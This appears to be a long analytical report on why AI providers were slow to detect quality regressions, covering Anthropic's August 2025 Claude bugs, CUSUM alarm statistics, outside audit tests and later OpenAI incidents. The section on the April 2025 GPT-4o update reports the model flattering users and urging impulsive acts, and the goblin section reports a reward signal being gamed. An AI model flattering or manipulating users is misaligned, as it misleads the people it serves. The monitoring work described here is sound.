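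Anthropic's benchmarks may not have gone through the faulty part of the system. After the incident, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on "true production systems" and gave the routing error as an example of what this would catch. This suggests that its regular tests often reached the model by another path. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server cannot detect that the load balancer is sending users' requests to the wrong servers.

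Spot checks were unlikely to find the routing error. An engineer who sent 20 separate requests in early August had a 15% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and would still have had to notice that the answer was worse than usual. Anthropic did not describe the canary results for any of the faulty changes. Canary releases are good at catching crashes and slow responses, but these bugs mostly caused neither. The compiler bug also depended on batch size and model configuration, so a canary group running under different conditions could have missed it.

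In a Hacker News comment quoted by InfoQ, the software engineer Mike Hearn criticized the "apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks that a piece of code returns the right result. Anthropic had published a short program that reproduced the compiler bug, but the program only printed its output, so a person had to judge whether it was correct.

Hearn's point is strong for the compiler bug. The ranking step should always keep the most likely token, so a test of that step has a definite right answer and none of a benchmark's noise. Anthropic had also seen the same symptom in December 2024, so it had good reason to keep testing for it. But the test would have had to run on Google's chips with one of the batch sizes that triggered the defect, and Anthropic may have tests it did not publish. A unit test of the ranking code would not have caught the routing error, which took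 by far the longest to discover.

### Why the complaints were hard to use

A Reddit post that calls Claude "dumber" gives an engineer almost no information for finding a bug. One user in the *Incident Report* thread asked how Anthropic could approach a fault described as "reports of degraded quality", and how it would know when it had fixed the fault. The conversation behind a complaint would help, because it shows the question, the bad answer and the model involved. But Anthropic wrote that its privacy and security controls limit when engineers can look at conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback.

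This better explains why Anthropic was slow to diagnose the bugs than why it was slow to notice them. Staff can see that complaints are rising without reading private conversations, and some users offered to share evidence. One user, mh-, invited anyone at Anthropic to get in touch for links to the failed conversations and claimed to have "dozens". Claude's apps have a thumbs-down button and Claude Code has a command for reporting bugs, but someone who complains on a forum may never use either.

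Anthropic's next explanation is that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. In the last week of August, an engineer who suspected Sonnet 4 would also have found complaints about Opus 4.1. A fault in Google's chips would have explained the stray characters but not the misrouted requests on Bedrock. Many customers saw nothing wrong. One who used Claude Code through Google's Vertex AI wrote in a Hacker News thread on the postmortem that they had never noticed a decline, which fits the tiny share of requests that Anthropic misrouted there.

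That confusion began only on 25 August, though. For the first 20 days, the routing error was the only one of the three bugs active, so overlapping symptoms cannot explain why Anthropic missed it then. The small share of affected requests explains that much better.

### The spike of 29 August

Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day a routine load-balancing change began sending many more short requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic knew that complaints were rising but "didn't immediately make the connection" to the change. It wrote that it had no clear way to link online reports to each of its recent changes.

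The connection was easy to miss because engineers would not ordinarily expect load balancing to affect the quality of answers. The change had also worsened an existing bug, which was more than three weeks old by then.

Anthropic also posted its notice about the two Opus models that same day, so staff who saw angry posts that afternoon could reasonably have blamed them on a fault they had already found. New usage limits for Claude Code had arrived the day before, according to the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late*, and these would have caused angry posts too. Anthropic has not said whether either the notice or the limits misled its staff.

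Reversing the load-balancing change on 29 August would have prevented most of the misrouting that followed, including the peak of 16%, even if nobody had yet understood the cause.

User reports became more useful once the engineers knew what to look for. After finding the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5, they noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted it and rolled back the change there too. But users disagreed about Opus 3. The user idonotknowwhy had written around 10 September that it was unaffected, about two days before Anthropic added it to its list of affected models.

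### How far should a company trust such complaints?

Willison commented on the Opus notice of 29 August that complaints about models getting worse often turn out to be "unfounded", and that this case was notable because the fault was real. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reported a year earlier that a Reddit post claiming Claude had "absolutely got dumbed down" had won wide agreement. Alex Albert of Anthropic replied, in a statement that Willison preserved, that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that the company had changed neither the model nor the software that serves it.

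Users might understandably think a model has got worse when it hasn't. One person who replied to mh- argued that users remember a new model's early successes and forget its failures. Another thought that after a few months people expect more of the model, give it harder jobs, run into its limits more often and conclude that it has declined. In August 2025 users could also compare Claude with GPT-5. Willison noted that GPT-5's release coincided with the bugs, and he considered it the first truly competitive alternative to Claude for writing code since June 2024.

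These arguments apply to any wave of complaints, including one caused by a real fault. Another user in the thread observed that it is very hard to disprove the claim that people are only imagining a decline. Anthropic's 2024 denial is also weaker evidence than it once seemed, because an initial investigation with similar evaluations might well have missed a bug like those of 2025.

The most credible complaints compare results on the same task before and after a suspected change. In the *Incident Report* thread, a user called jjani wrote that around November 2024, developers were testing an earlier Claude model on prompts that should produce answers of about 6,000 tokens. Overnight, the answers began stopping below 2,000 tokens and ending with an offer to continue, while short tasks were unaffected. jjani blamed a hidden change to the system prompt, which nobody in the thread could confirm.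 But users' rising expectations are a much weaker explanation for a sudden drop in length on the same prompts than for a feeling that Claude has become stupid.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concluded from the postmortem that "users were right". Something had broken, but many individual complaints probably had other causes. In 2026 Anthropic again found it hard to distinguish complaints about Claude Code from normal variation. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that these complaints too had proved to be "grounded in real problems".

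### Did Anthropic answer too late?

*Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late*, an angry account by a paying Claude Code user, says Anthropic stayed silent while its forums filled with people cancelling their subscriptions. It says the company spoke up only after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, shared a screenshot of one of those forums.

Altman's post did come before Anthropic's announcement. A user in the *Incident Report* thread linked to what is presumably the same post, and its ID on X dates it to 17:48 UTC on 8 September, about six and a half hours before Anthropic's entry about Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 appeared. But Anthropic had deployed its fixes days earlier, so Altman can at most have hurried the announcement. Journalists may also have hurried it, since The Decoder had asked Anthropic about the complaints.

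Anthropic admitted the Opus fault on 29 August, so it had not been completely silent. The criticism that it stayed silent is much fairer for Sonnet 4, whose users waited nearly five weeks after the routing error began for any acknowledgement. That acknowledgement came at least four days after Anthropic had begun to deploy the fix.

mh-, who has built large systems, could see why a business would not post that "things are worsening but we're not exactly sure why". Such a notice might alarm customers and attract complaints that have nothing to do with the fault. Still, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it to "identify and isolate these bugs". A public request for examples in August might have brought those reports in sooner.

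### Was the decline deliberate?

The user naiv claimed in the *Incident Report* thread that Anthropic had degraded its models "100% on purpose", because Claude Code had become so popular that the company was running out of capacity or losing money. The blogger suspected the same motive and demanded routing percentages and exact rollout times.

The suspicion had some basis. Anthropic's head of reliability had conceded that the company was short of capacity for much of July and August. In its notice of 29 August, saved by IsDown, Anthropic wrote that it often makes changes to improve the "efficiency and throughput" of its models, always intending to keep quality the same. One user took this as an admission that the company tampered with its models. Willison, posting as simonw, replied that a company can make its serving software more efficient without changing the model's weights, as long as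 the answers don't suffer, but in this case they had.

Anthropic wrote on 9 September that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors", and on 17 September that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. One person who replied to mh- pointed out that the first denial does not rule out quantization, storing a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. If the company's own tests showed no loss, it could sincerely deny degrading anything, even if users noticed a difference.

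The known faults do not look like a plan to save money. Putting Thai characters in an English answer saves nothing, and a model that discards the most probable word makes mistakes that users pay to correct. The timing also doesn't fit rationing, because the worst hour of misrouting fell on Sunday 31 August, the day before an American public holiday, when demand for a programming tool was probably low. The timing is weak evidence, since both the date and the percentage of requests misrouted come from Anthropic.

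The users who blamed cost-saving were partly right about the mechanism, because two of the three bugs arose in code meant to make the servers faster. Some guesses in the *Incident Report* thread were close, eight days before the company explained anything. One user suggested that queries were going to the wrong model, and another blamed floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle fractions.

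A later dispute shows that Anthropic sometimes makes deliberate trade-offs. In April 2026 users again accused it of weakening Claude to save computing power. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company said it had changed the default level of reasoning in Claude Code but denied doing so because it was short of computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that it had made the change quietly, to save tokens. That makes the suspicions of 2025 less far-fetched, but no evidence has emerged that anyone at Anthropic intended the faults of August 2025.

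### Was it a gray failure?

Engineers of large cloud services already had a term, "gray failure", for faults that users notice but monitoring misses. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a study of incidents at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, defines it as a state in which at least one user of a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own monitors show it as healthy. A user can be a person or another program.

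| | Users see no problem | Users see a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitors see no problem** | Healthy, or a fault too small to matter | Gray failure |
| **Monitors see a problem** | Early warning or false alarm | Ordinary failure, which staff can start to repair |

In one of the paper's examples, a faulty driver cut a virtual machine off from the network. The monitoring program still received the machine's regular signals, which took a different route through the host computer, so it reported the machine as healthy. Nobody repaired the machine until a user complained. Anthropic's routing error looks similar if the company's tests bypassed the load balancer.

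Huang and colleagues describe two other problems that fit Anthropic's case. One is a "blame game", in which a storage fault crashes a virtual machine and monitoring tools attribute the crash to the machine. The other is the "Heisenbug", an old name for a bug that seems to vanish when someone studies it. The compiler bug was similar in that its behaviour could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

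The paper's account of how these failures develop fits the three Claude bugs less well. In that account, a small fault typically grows until it brings the system down, and monitors then detect it. The three bugs never brought Claude down. The routing error did grow, but only because of a separate change. Anthropic also says user reports helped it find the bugs.

The definition of gray failure is also too loose for a chatbot. A user's observation at Azure is usually a measurement, such as a failed attempt to read a disk, but with Claude it is often an opinion about an answer. Among millions of users, somebody always thinks the model has got worse. If one unhappy user were enough to meet the definition, Claude would always be in gray failure, including in August 2024, when Anthropic found nothing wrong.

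Gray failure therefore explains why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs, but not why the complaints took so long to have an effect. In the Azure example, nobody responsible for the machine knew about the fault until a user reported it. Anthropic had reports from early August but took about three weeks to act on them, because it couldn't reliably tell a real fault from the usual complaints. Huang and colleagues suggest combining observations from many parts of a system, and at Azure they traced disk failures to overloaded storage by mapping the failures onto the network. To do something similar, Anthropic would have needed to know which server had produced each bad answer, information that a Reddit post doesn't include.

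## How quickly could statistical monitoring have raised an alarm?

People complain about Claude every day, so in August 2025 Anthropic had to judge whether complaints had risen by more than chance would explain. Factory inspectors have a similar problem, because a machine always makes some bad parts and they want to know quickly when it starts making more. If the rise is small, no single batch looks unusual, so an inspector who judges each batch separately may miss it for a long time.

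In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed the method statisticians call the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, describes his idea as adding up the evidence as it comes in instead of ignoring past observations. A chatbot company could apply CUSUM to thumbs-down votes.

### How the cumulative-sum rule works

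The engineer first picks two complaint rates, the normal rate $p_0$ and the rate $p_1$ to expect during a fault. The rule keeps a score $S$, which starts at zero and changes after every answer:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\ S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{P_1(x_n)}{P_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Here $x_n$ records whether answer $n$ drew a complaint, and $P_1(x_n)$ and $P_0(x_n)$ are the probabilities of that outcome with and without the fault. Complaints are more likely during a fault, so each one raises the score, while each answer without a complaint lowers it a little. The alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold.

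If 1% of answers normally draw a complaint and a fault would raise this to 4.04%, each complaint adds about 1.4 to the score and each answer without one subtracts about 0.03.

| What happens | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 answers without a complaint | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Another complaint | +1.4 | 2.5 |
| 50 answers without a complaint | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| 50 more | −1.6 | 0, the lowest possible score |

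In normal service the score keeps falling back to zero, but during the fault it rises by an average of 0.026 per answer. Without the floor at zero, months of good service would push the score far below zero, and after a new fault began it would have to climb back up before triggering an alarm.

A high threshold gives few false alarms but a long delay, and a low one does the opposite.

### How long the alarm takes

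Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how good such an alarm can be. He required the average number of observations between false alarms to be at least some figure $A$, and looked for the rule with the shortest average delay in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he proved CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest possible as $A$ grows. For complaints, that delay in requests is roughly

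$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln A}{D(p_1\|p_0)}, \qquad D(p_1\|p_0) = p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two rates are. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each observation after the change adds $D$ units of evidence on average, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches $\ln A$.

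Because the delay grows with the logarithm of $A$, raising $A$ from a million requests to a billion makes false alarms a thousand times rarer but lengthens the delay by only half.

Suppose that 1% of normal answers and 20% of faulty ones draw a complaint, that $A$ is one billion, and that the service handles 10 million requests a day. These figures are invented. A false alarm would then come about once every 100 days. Anthropic reported the two shares of faulty traffic used below for its routing error, one for the early period and one for the worst hour.

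| Share of traffic that is faulty | Complaint rate | $D$ | Requests until the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.15% | 0.00011 | About 186,000 | 27 minutes |
| 16% | 4.04% | 0.026 | About 780 | 7 seconds |

The times exclude the delay before users click the button. For a small fault, $D$ is roughly proportional to the square of the rise in complaints, so halving the share of faulty traffic about quadruples the number of requests needed.

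The detection time depends heavily on what share of the faulty answers users complain about. If they complained about only 2% instead of 20%, the smaller fault would raise the complaint rate from 1% to 1.008%, and the alarm would go off only after about 64 million requests, or more than six days.

### Why a busy service can still miss a small fault

The formula's estimate of 27 minutes looks far too optimistic, given that Anthropic took between 16 and 30 days to notice the routing error. Much of the optimism comes from two assumptions behind the formula that do not hold for complaints about a chatbot. *Quickest Change Detection* notes that the early theory assumed known rates before and after the change, and independent observations.

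The normal complaint rate drifts, because people complain more when the service is slow, when prices go up or when a rival releases a better model. If the rate rose to 1.2% for one of these reasons, an alarm tuned to the 0.8% fault would go off after about 115,000 requests, or 17 minutes, even though nothing was wrong with the answers. Any lasting rise above about 1.07% would set it off eventually. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm, or they would retune it to respond only to bigger rises and miss the small fault.

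Complaints also come in clusters. An alarm tuned to the 16% fault goes off after 15 complaints in a row, and one angry person could send all 15. Sticky routing clusters the bad answers too. If 3,720 people sent the 186,000 requests, 50 each, perfectly sticky routing would give all the bad answers to about 30 of them, and the alarm would depend on whether those 30 people complain.

More data solves neither problem. More requests would let the company measure the complaint rate more precisely, but it still couldn't tell whether a fault or a price rise had pushed the rate up. The extra complaints would also arrive in the same clusters, so the formula would still count several complaints from one person in one afternoon as separate pieces of evidence.

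Comparing servers would help more. In the example, a separate score for short requests on the long-context servers would set off the alarm after about 48 misrouted requests, which would arrive among the first 6,000 requests overall. Drift would hardly matter, because the ordinary complaint rate would have to exceed 6% before that score began to climb. Staff could routinely keep a score for every combination of server group and request length, without first suspecting a routing error. As long as each request counted towards only one score, total false alarms would stay about the same. The clusters would remain a problem, since one heavy user could send all 48 requests.

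### Counting a specific symptom

Some faults produce errors that a program can recognise. Suppose stray foreign characters normally appear in one answer in 10 million, and a fault raises this to one in 10,000. An alarm with the same $A$ would need only about 35,000 requests, which would arrive in about five minutes at 10 million a day.

That fault affects 80 times fewer answers than the 0.8% fault, yet the alarm goes off five times sooner, because the symptom is so rare in normal service that three or four cases are enough to trigger it. Drift is also much less likely to cause a false alarm, because the ordinary rate would have to rise more than a hundredfold before the score began to climb.

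The counter has to distinguish a stray Thai greeting from one in a Thai lesson, for instance by checking whether the question mentions or contains Thai. Similar counters could have tracked ChatGPT's endless repetition of one word, or Grok's remarks about South Africa under posts on other subjects. But somebody has to think of the symptom before the fault occurs. xAI was unlikely to have written a counter for South Africa in advance, although a general check for replies unrelated to the question might have worked.

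If an event should never happen, such as the compiler bug in Claude dropping the most likely token, one case is enough to raise an alarm. Anthropic could have checked for this on a small sample of live requests, although the check might have changed the bug's behaviour, as debugging tools sometimes did.

### Asking the same questions again and again

Users ask different things every day, and their patience varies. A tester who sends the same prompts every time avoids both sources of drift and doesn't need the company's help.

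The obvious way to monitor a model is to repeat a benchmark, but this is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, at a cost of $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

The paper's own method requires much less. The tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token back, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) of the most likely tokens. These values vary between identical requests, partly because the chip processes other people's requests in the same batch. The tester therefore averages them over several requests and measures how far the averages have moved, then shuffles the old and new results together many times to see how often chance alone produces a shift that large.

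The researchers tried this on five open models that they had altered by known amounts, for instance by adding noise to the weights. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the results and the price of hourly checks at OpenAI's rates for GPT-4.1.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
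|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares whole answers | 0.670 | $146 |

For live services, the researchers compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the previous 24, so a change would take up to a day to show fully. They set a very high threshold for reporting a change, 12 standard deviations above the recent average, because nobody could tell them which alarms were real.

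The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider can also block such a test unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. At temperature zero, tiny numerical differences determine which token the model returns, so repeating the same prompt produces both. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one token appears.

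The tester finds such prompts by sending many short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The tester then chooses five, sends each 50 times to build a reference, and sends each three times in every later check. This setup costs about $2.20 a year with hourly checks, and it scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models.

Three requests per prompt is very few. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three requests will return the same one a quarter of the time, so all five prompts would look changed by chance about once in 1,000 checks. In their live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The other seven were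 not directly confirmed.

### Comparing the service with a reference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar they are. Similarity $k$ is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token or character. For each prompt, the test estimates

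$$\text{distance} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the copy, and $z$ and $z'$ are two from the service. If both run the same model, answers are as similar across the two groups as within each group, and the distance is close to zero.

With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included storing the weights with fewer digits and adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and one of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded the company. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw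 the results before publication.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warned that a pass does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

These tests work best when every answer comes from the altered model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to catch services that alter only some answers. It sends each prompt to the service once and to a trusted copy of the model 100 times, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's by how unlikely the words are. Every rank is equally likely if the models match, so if the service's answers keep landing near one end, something has changed.

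With 100 prompts, the test detected a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules 86% to 90% of the time, averaged over every possible share of altered answers from none to all. If the test never raised an alarm below a certain share and always did above it, that share would be 10% to 14% of traffic. The test did no better than chance at detecting a milder change, storing the model in 8-bit form, for two of the three models.

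In *API-TAIL*, which presents the most recent of these tests, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as the temperature or a default system prompt. A test that tolerates all such settings has to ignore many small differences. When they adapted the two older tests to tolerate these settings, neither detected a service that sent 10% of 200 requests to another model.

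Mei and colleagues' own test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole set of answers, which accounts for most of the harmless differences. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely for the claimed model and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, set between five and eight in 200 depending on the setup. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups, for less than 16 cents in API charges. In one of the other setups, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never did. The researchers work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and adapted the rival tests themselves, so the comparison needs an independent check.

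Their test and Zhu and colleagues' test both need the model's weights. The companies had the weights of the models behind the ChatGPT, Grok and Claude faults, but outsiders did not. Gao and colleagues' test can use a service's earlier answers as the reference, so outsiders could have used it to track a closed model such as Claude over time.

### Public trackers of coding performance

MarginLab, an outside group, began testing Claude every day because of Anthropic's postmortem on the 2025 bugs, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Its tracker runs the latest version of Claude Code on programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a public benchmark, and reports the share that Claude solves. Because the tracker uses the app itself, it can also detect faults in the app that a test of the API would miss.

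The tracker is slow, though. It runs 50 tasks a day, and *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change in the pass rate that it needs before the result counts as statistically significant:

| Tasks | Time at 50 a day | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 13.8% |
| 350 | 1 week | 4.8% |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | 2.3% |

qwesr123, in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, a Hacker News thread, reported that the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over a month. By these thresholds, a week's results would not have been enough to establish a drop of that size. Running 50 tasks costs about $100 to $150 at API prices, so getting four weeks' precision in a single day would cost roughly $2,800 to $4,200.

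Another tracker, Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, plots daily scores for Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's rival tool, with 90% confidence intervals. Even if a tool never changed, about nine or ten of its 95 intervals would miss its true pass rate by chance, so people can easily misread daily results.

### Which of the faults could outsiders have caught?

| Fault | Most promising outside test | Likely result |
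|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2024 | Ask ChatGPT for several long answers every hour | A quick catch, if the requests reached a faulty server |
| Grok, May 2025 | Ask Grok a neutral question on X every ten minutes | A catch within hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Tag Grok in hostile threads on X | A possible catch, but neutral questions might have found nothing |
| Claude, routing error | Send many short requests from many accounts | A miss at 0.8%, and a possible catch near 16% |
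| Claude, corruption bug | Scan long answers for characters from other scripts | Unknown, because Anthropic never gave the share of bad answers |
| Claude, compiler bug | Ask questions with only one sensible next word | A possible catch, if the requests met the right conditions |

Tests of xAI's API would probably have missed both Grok faults, because the faulty instructions belonged to the reply bot on X. The May fault would have been easy to detect on X itself. If one neutral question in ten drew an off-topic reply, a script that sent one every ten minutes would have had an 88% chance of getting at least one such reply within 3 hours and 20 minutes. On the likelier reading of xAI's start time, that period would have ended nearly four hours before Toler's post. The July fault was harder to test for in public, because a tester who provoked Grok in hostile threads would have added to the offensive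 posts.

Chauvin and colleagues mention the Claude bugs as a reason for building their detector, but it would probably have missed the routing error for most of the time the error lasted. Each check sends 15 requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, there is only an 11% chance that any of the 15 reaches a wrong server, and one odd token in 15 would not count as a change. Mei and colleagues' test would also have struggled, even with access to Claude's weights, because fewer than two of its 200 requests would have been misrouted on average. In the worst hour, about 32 would have been, but those answers still came from Sonnet 4, so they may not have looked unusual enough for the test to detect a change.

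A coding tracker like MarginLab's would have had trouble detecting the fault even at its peak, when 16% of requests went to a wrong server. If Claude normally solved half the tasks and failed every misrouted one, a whole day at that rate would have lowered its pass rate from 50% to 42%. This 8-point drop is well short of the 13.8-point change needed to raise an alarm in one day.

Because log-probability tracking is cheap, it could be run on many requests an hour to look for a small cluster of unusual results, which a test of averages would overlook. At GPT-4.1's prices, 1,000 requests an hour would cost about $140 a year. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about eight of them would be misrouted each hour, and their log probabilities might form such a cluster. The researchers did not test this, and Anthropic was not among the ten providers they monitored.

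A short, fixed question would have worked best for detecting the compiler bug. If Claude sometimes failed to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, a tester would need very few wrong answers to know that something had broken. The bug depended on batch size, so the tester would have had to ask at both busy and quiet times of day.

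## Have later regressions been noticed sooner?

xAI and Anthropic both promised, after their failures of 2025, to catch the next fault sooner. OpenAI made similar promises after an update of April 2025 that turned ChatGPT into a flatterer. The fairest way to judge progress is to compare each company with its own earlier record, because the three sell different products and disclose different amounts. A later fault helps only if the company has said when it began and what caused it, and few pass that test.

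### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

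The ChatGPT, Grok and Claude faults described so far did not change the model's weights, but this one came from training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's practice answers with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

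OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
| A specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

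OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions than to the unease some testers felt before the full release, and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. If that unease counts as noticing the problem, there was no detection delay, and users were exposed because OpenAI decided to release the update. But none of the testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and sensing that something is off falls well short of recognising a fault. OpenAI wrote that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, which gives a detection delay of two to four days.

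An alarm based on thumbs-down votes would probably not have gone off. The A/B test included those votes and its results still looked favourable, presumably because users who enjoyed the flattery had no reason to complain.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which it said reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. Peters reported in *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update* that it started on Monday night and reached free users first. Users were therefore exposed to the fault for three to four days before the prompt change and for about five to six days in all.

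Those figures hold only if the trouble started with the April release. Peters attributes the personality that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called "sycophant-y and annoying" to "recent updates", in the plural, so a milder version may have been around earlier. It is also unclear who noticed first. VentureBeat (2025) says that the rollback followed widespread reports, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching that weekend but doesn't date the first complaint.

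By comparison, OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024 within 24 hours, and that episode was over in less than two days. The later fault took longer to notice and to resolve. It was also much harder to see, because a single compliment might be deserved and so doesn't prove a fault the way a garbled answer does.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, block releases over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good, and announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

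### Goblins and a slow Codex

The next fault that OpenAI explained in detail was ChatGPT's overuse of words like "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates when the habit was first clearly noticed to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to count them. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52%.

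Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI had measured how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins but didn't find the result alarming. The habit grew more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most of the mentions were in answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Those answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer, on average, as the rest. A reward signal meant to teach the nerdy style had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers in other styles.

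OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause, and it picked up the habit too. To address this in Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins. It published its explanation only after people found that instruction in a file on GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

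The stray mentions of goblins did little harm, and OpenAI concedes that they may have started before GPT-5.1, so this case is weak evidence about detection delay. It does show that a company can notice a change early and still leave it in place for months because nobody thinks it matters.

Complaints about Codex itself were harder to explain. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report, describes user complaints dating from around 15 September, when OpenAI released a new model for the tool. The team saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use or in its main product metrics. It put some of its best engineers on the problem full time and found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug in the sampling step made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The report doesn't give a start date for either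 problem, so the detection delays can't be calculated.

The OpenAI team built a tool that let engineers trace a bad answer reported by a user to the exact hardware that had produced it. Anthropic had no such tool in August 2025. The OpenAI engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

Even so, the investigation missed a fault that was present at the time. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), written by the user who found the fault, reports that a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025 removed settings that tell other programs where to find their libraries. Programs that Codex ran could then fall back on slower libraries. In one test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71 seconds.

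The faulty version was 0.43. In its October investigation, OpenAI had evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards and found that they performed equally well, perhaps because its test machines didn't depend on the missing settings. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The fault was in software on users' own computers and affected only some setups, so it is not closely comparable to the ChatGPT cases, but it shows how long a fault can last when the tests don't resemble what customers do.

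The strongest hint that OpenAI now notices regressions sooner dates from May 2026, but the evidence is thin. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) quotes posts on X by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex. On 15 May he wrote that the team was looking into reports of worse answers. The next morning he announced that it had fixed two issues that "could explain" a decline over roughly the last 48 hours. If that figure is right, OpenAI noticed the decline in less than two days. No postmortem followed, and Sottiaux didn't say what the two issues were, so outsiders can't check when they began.

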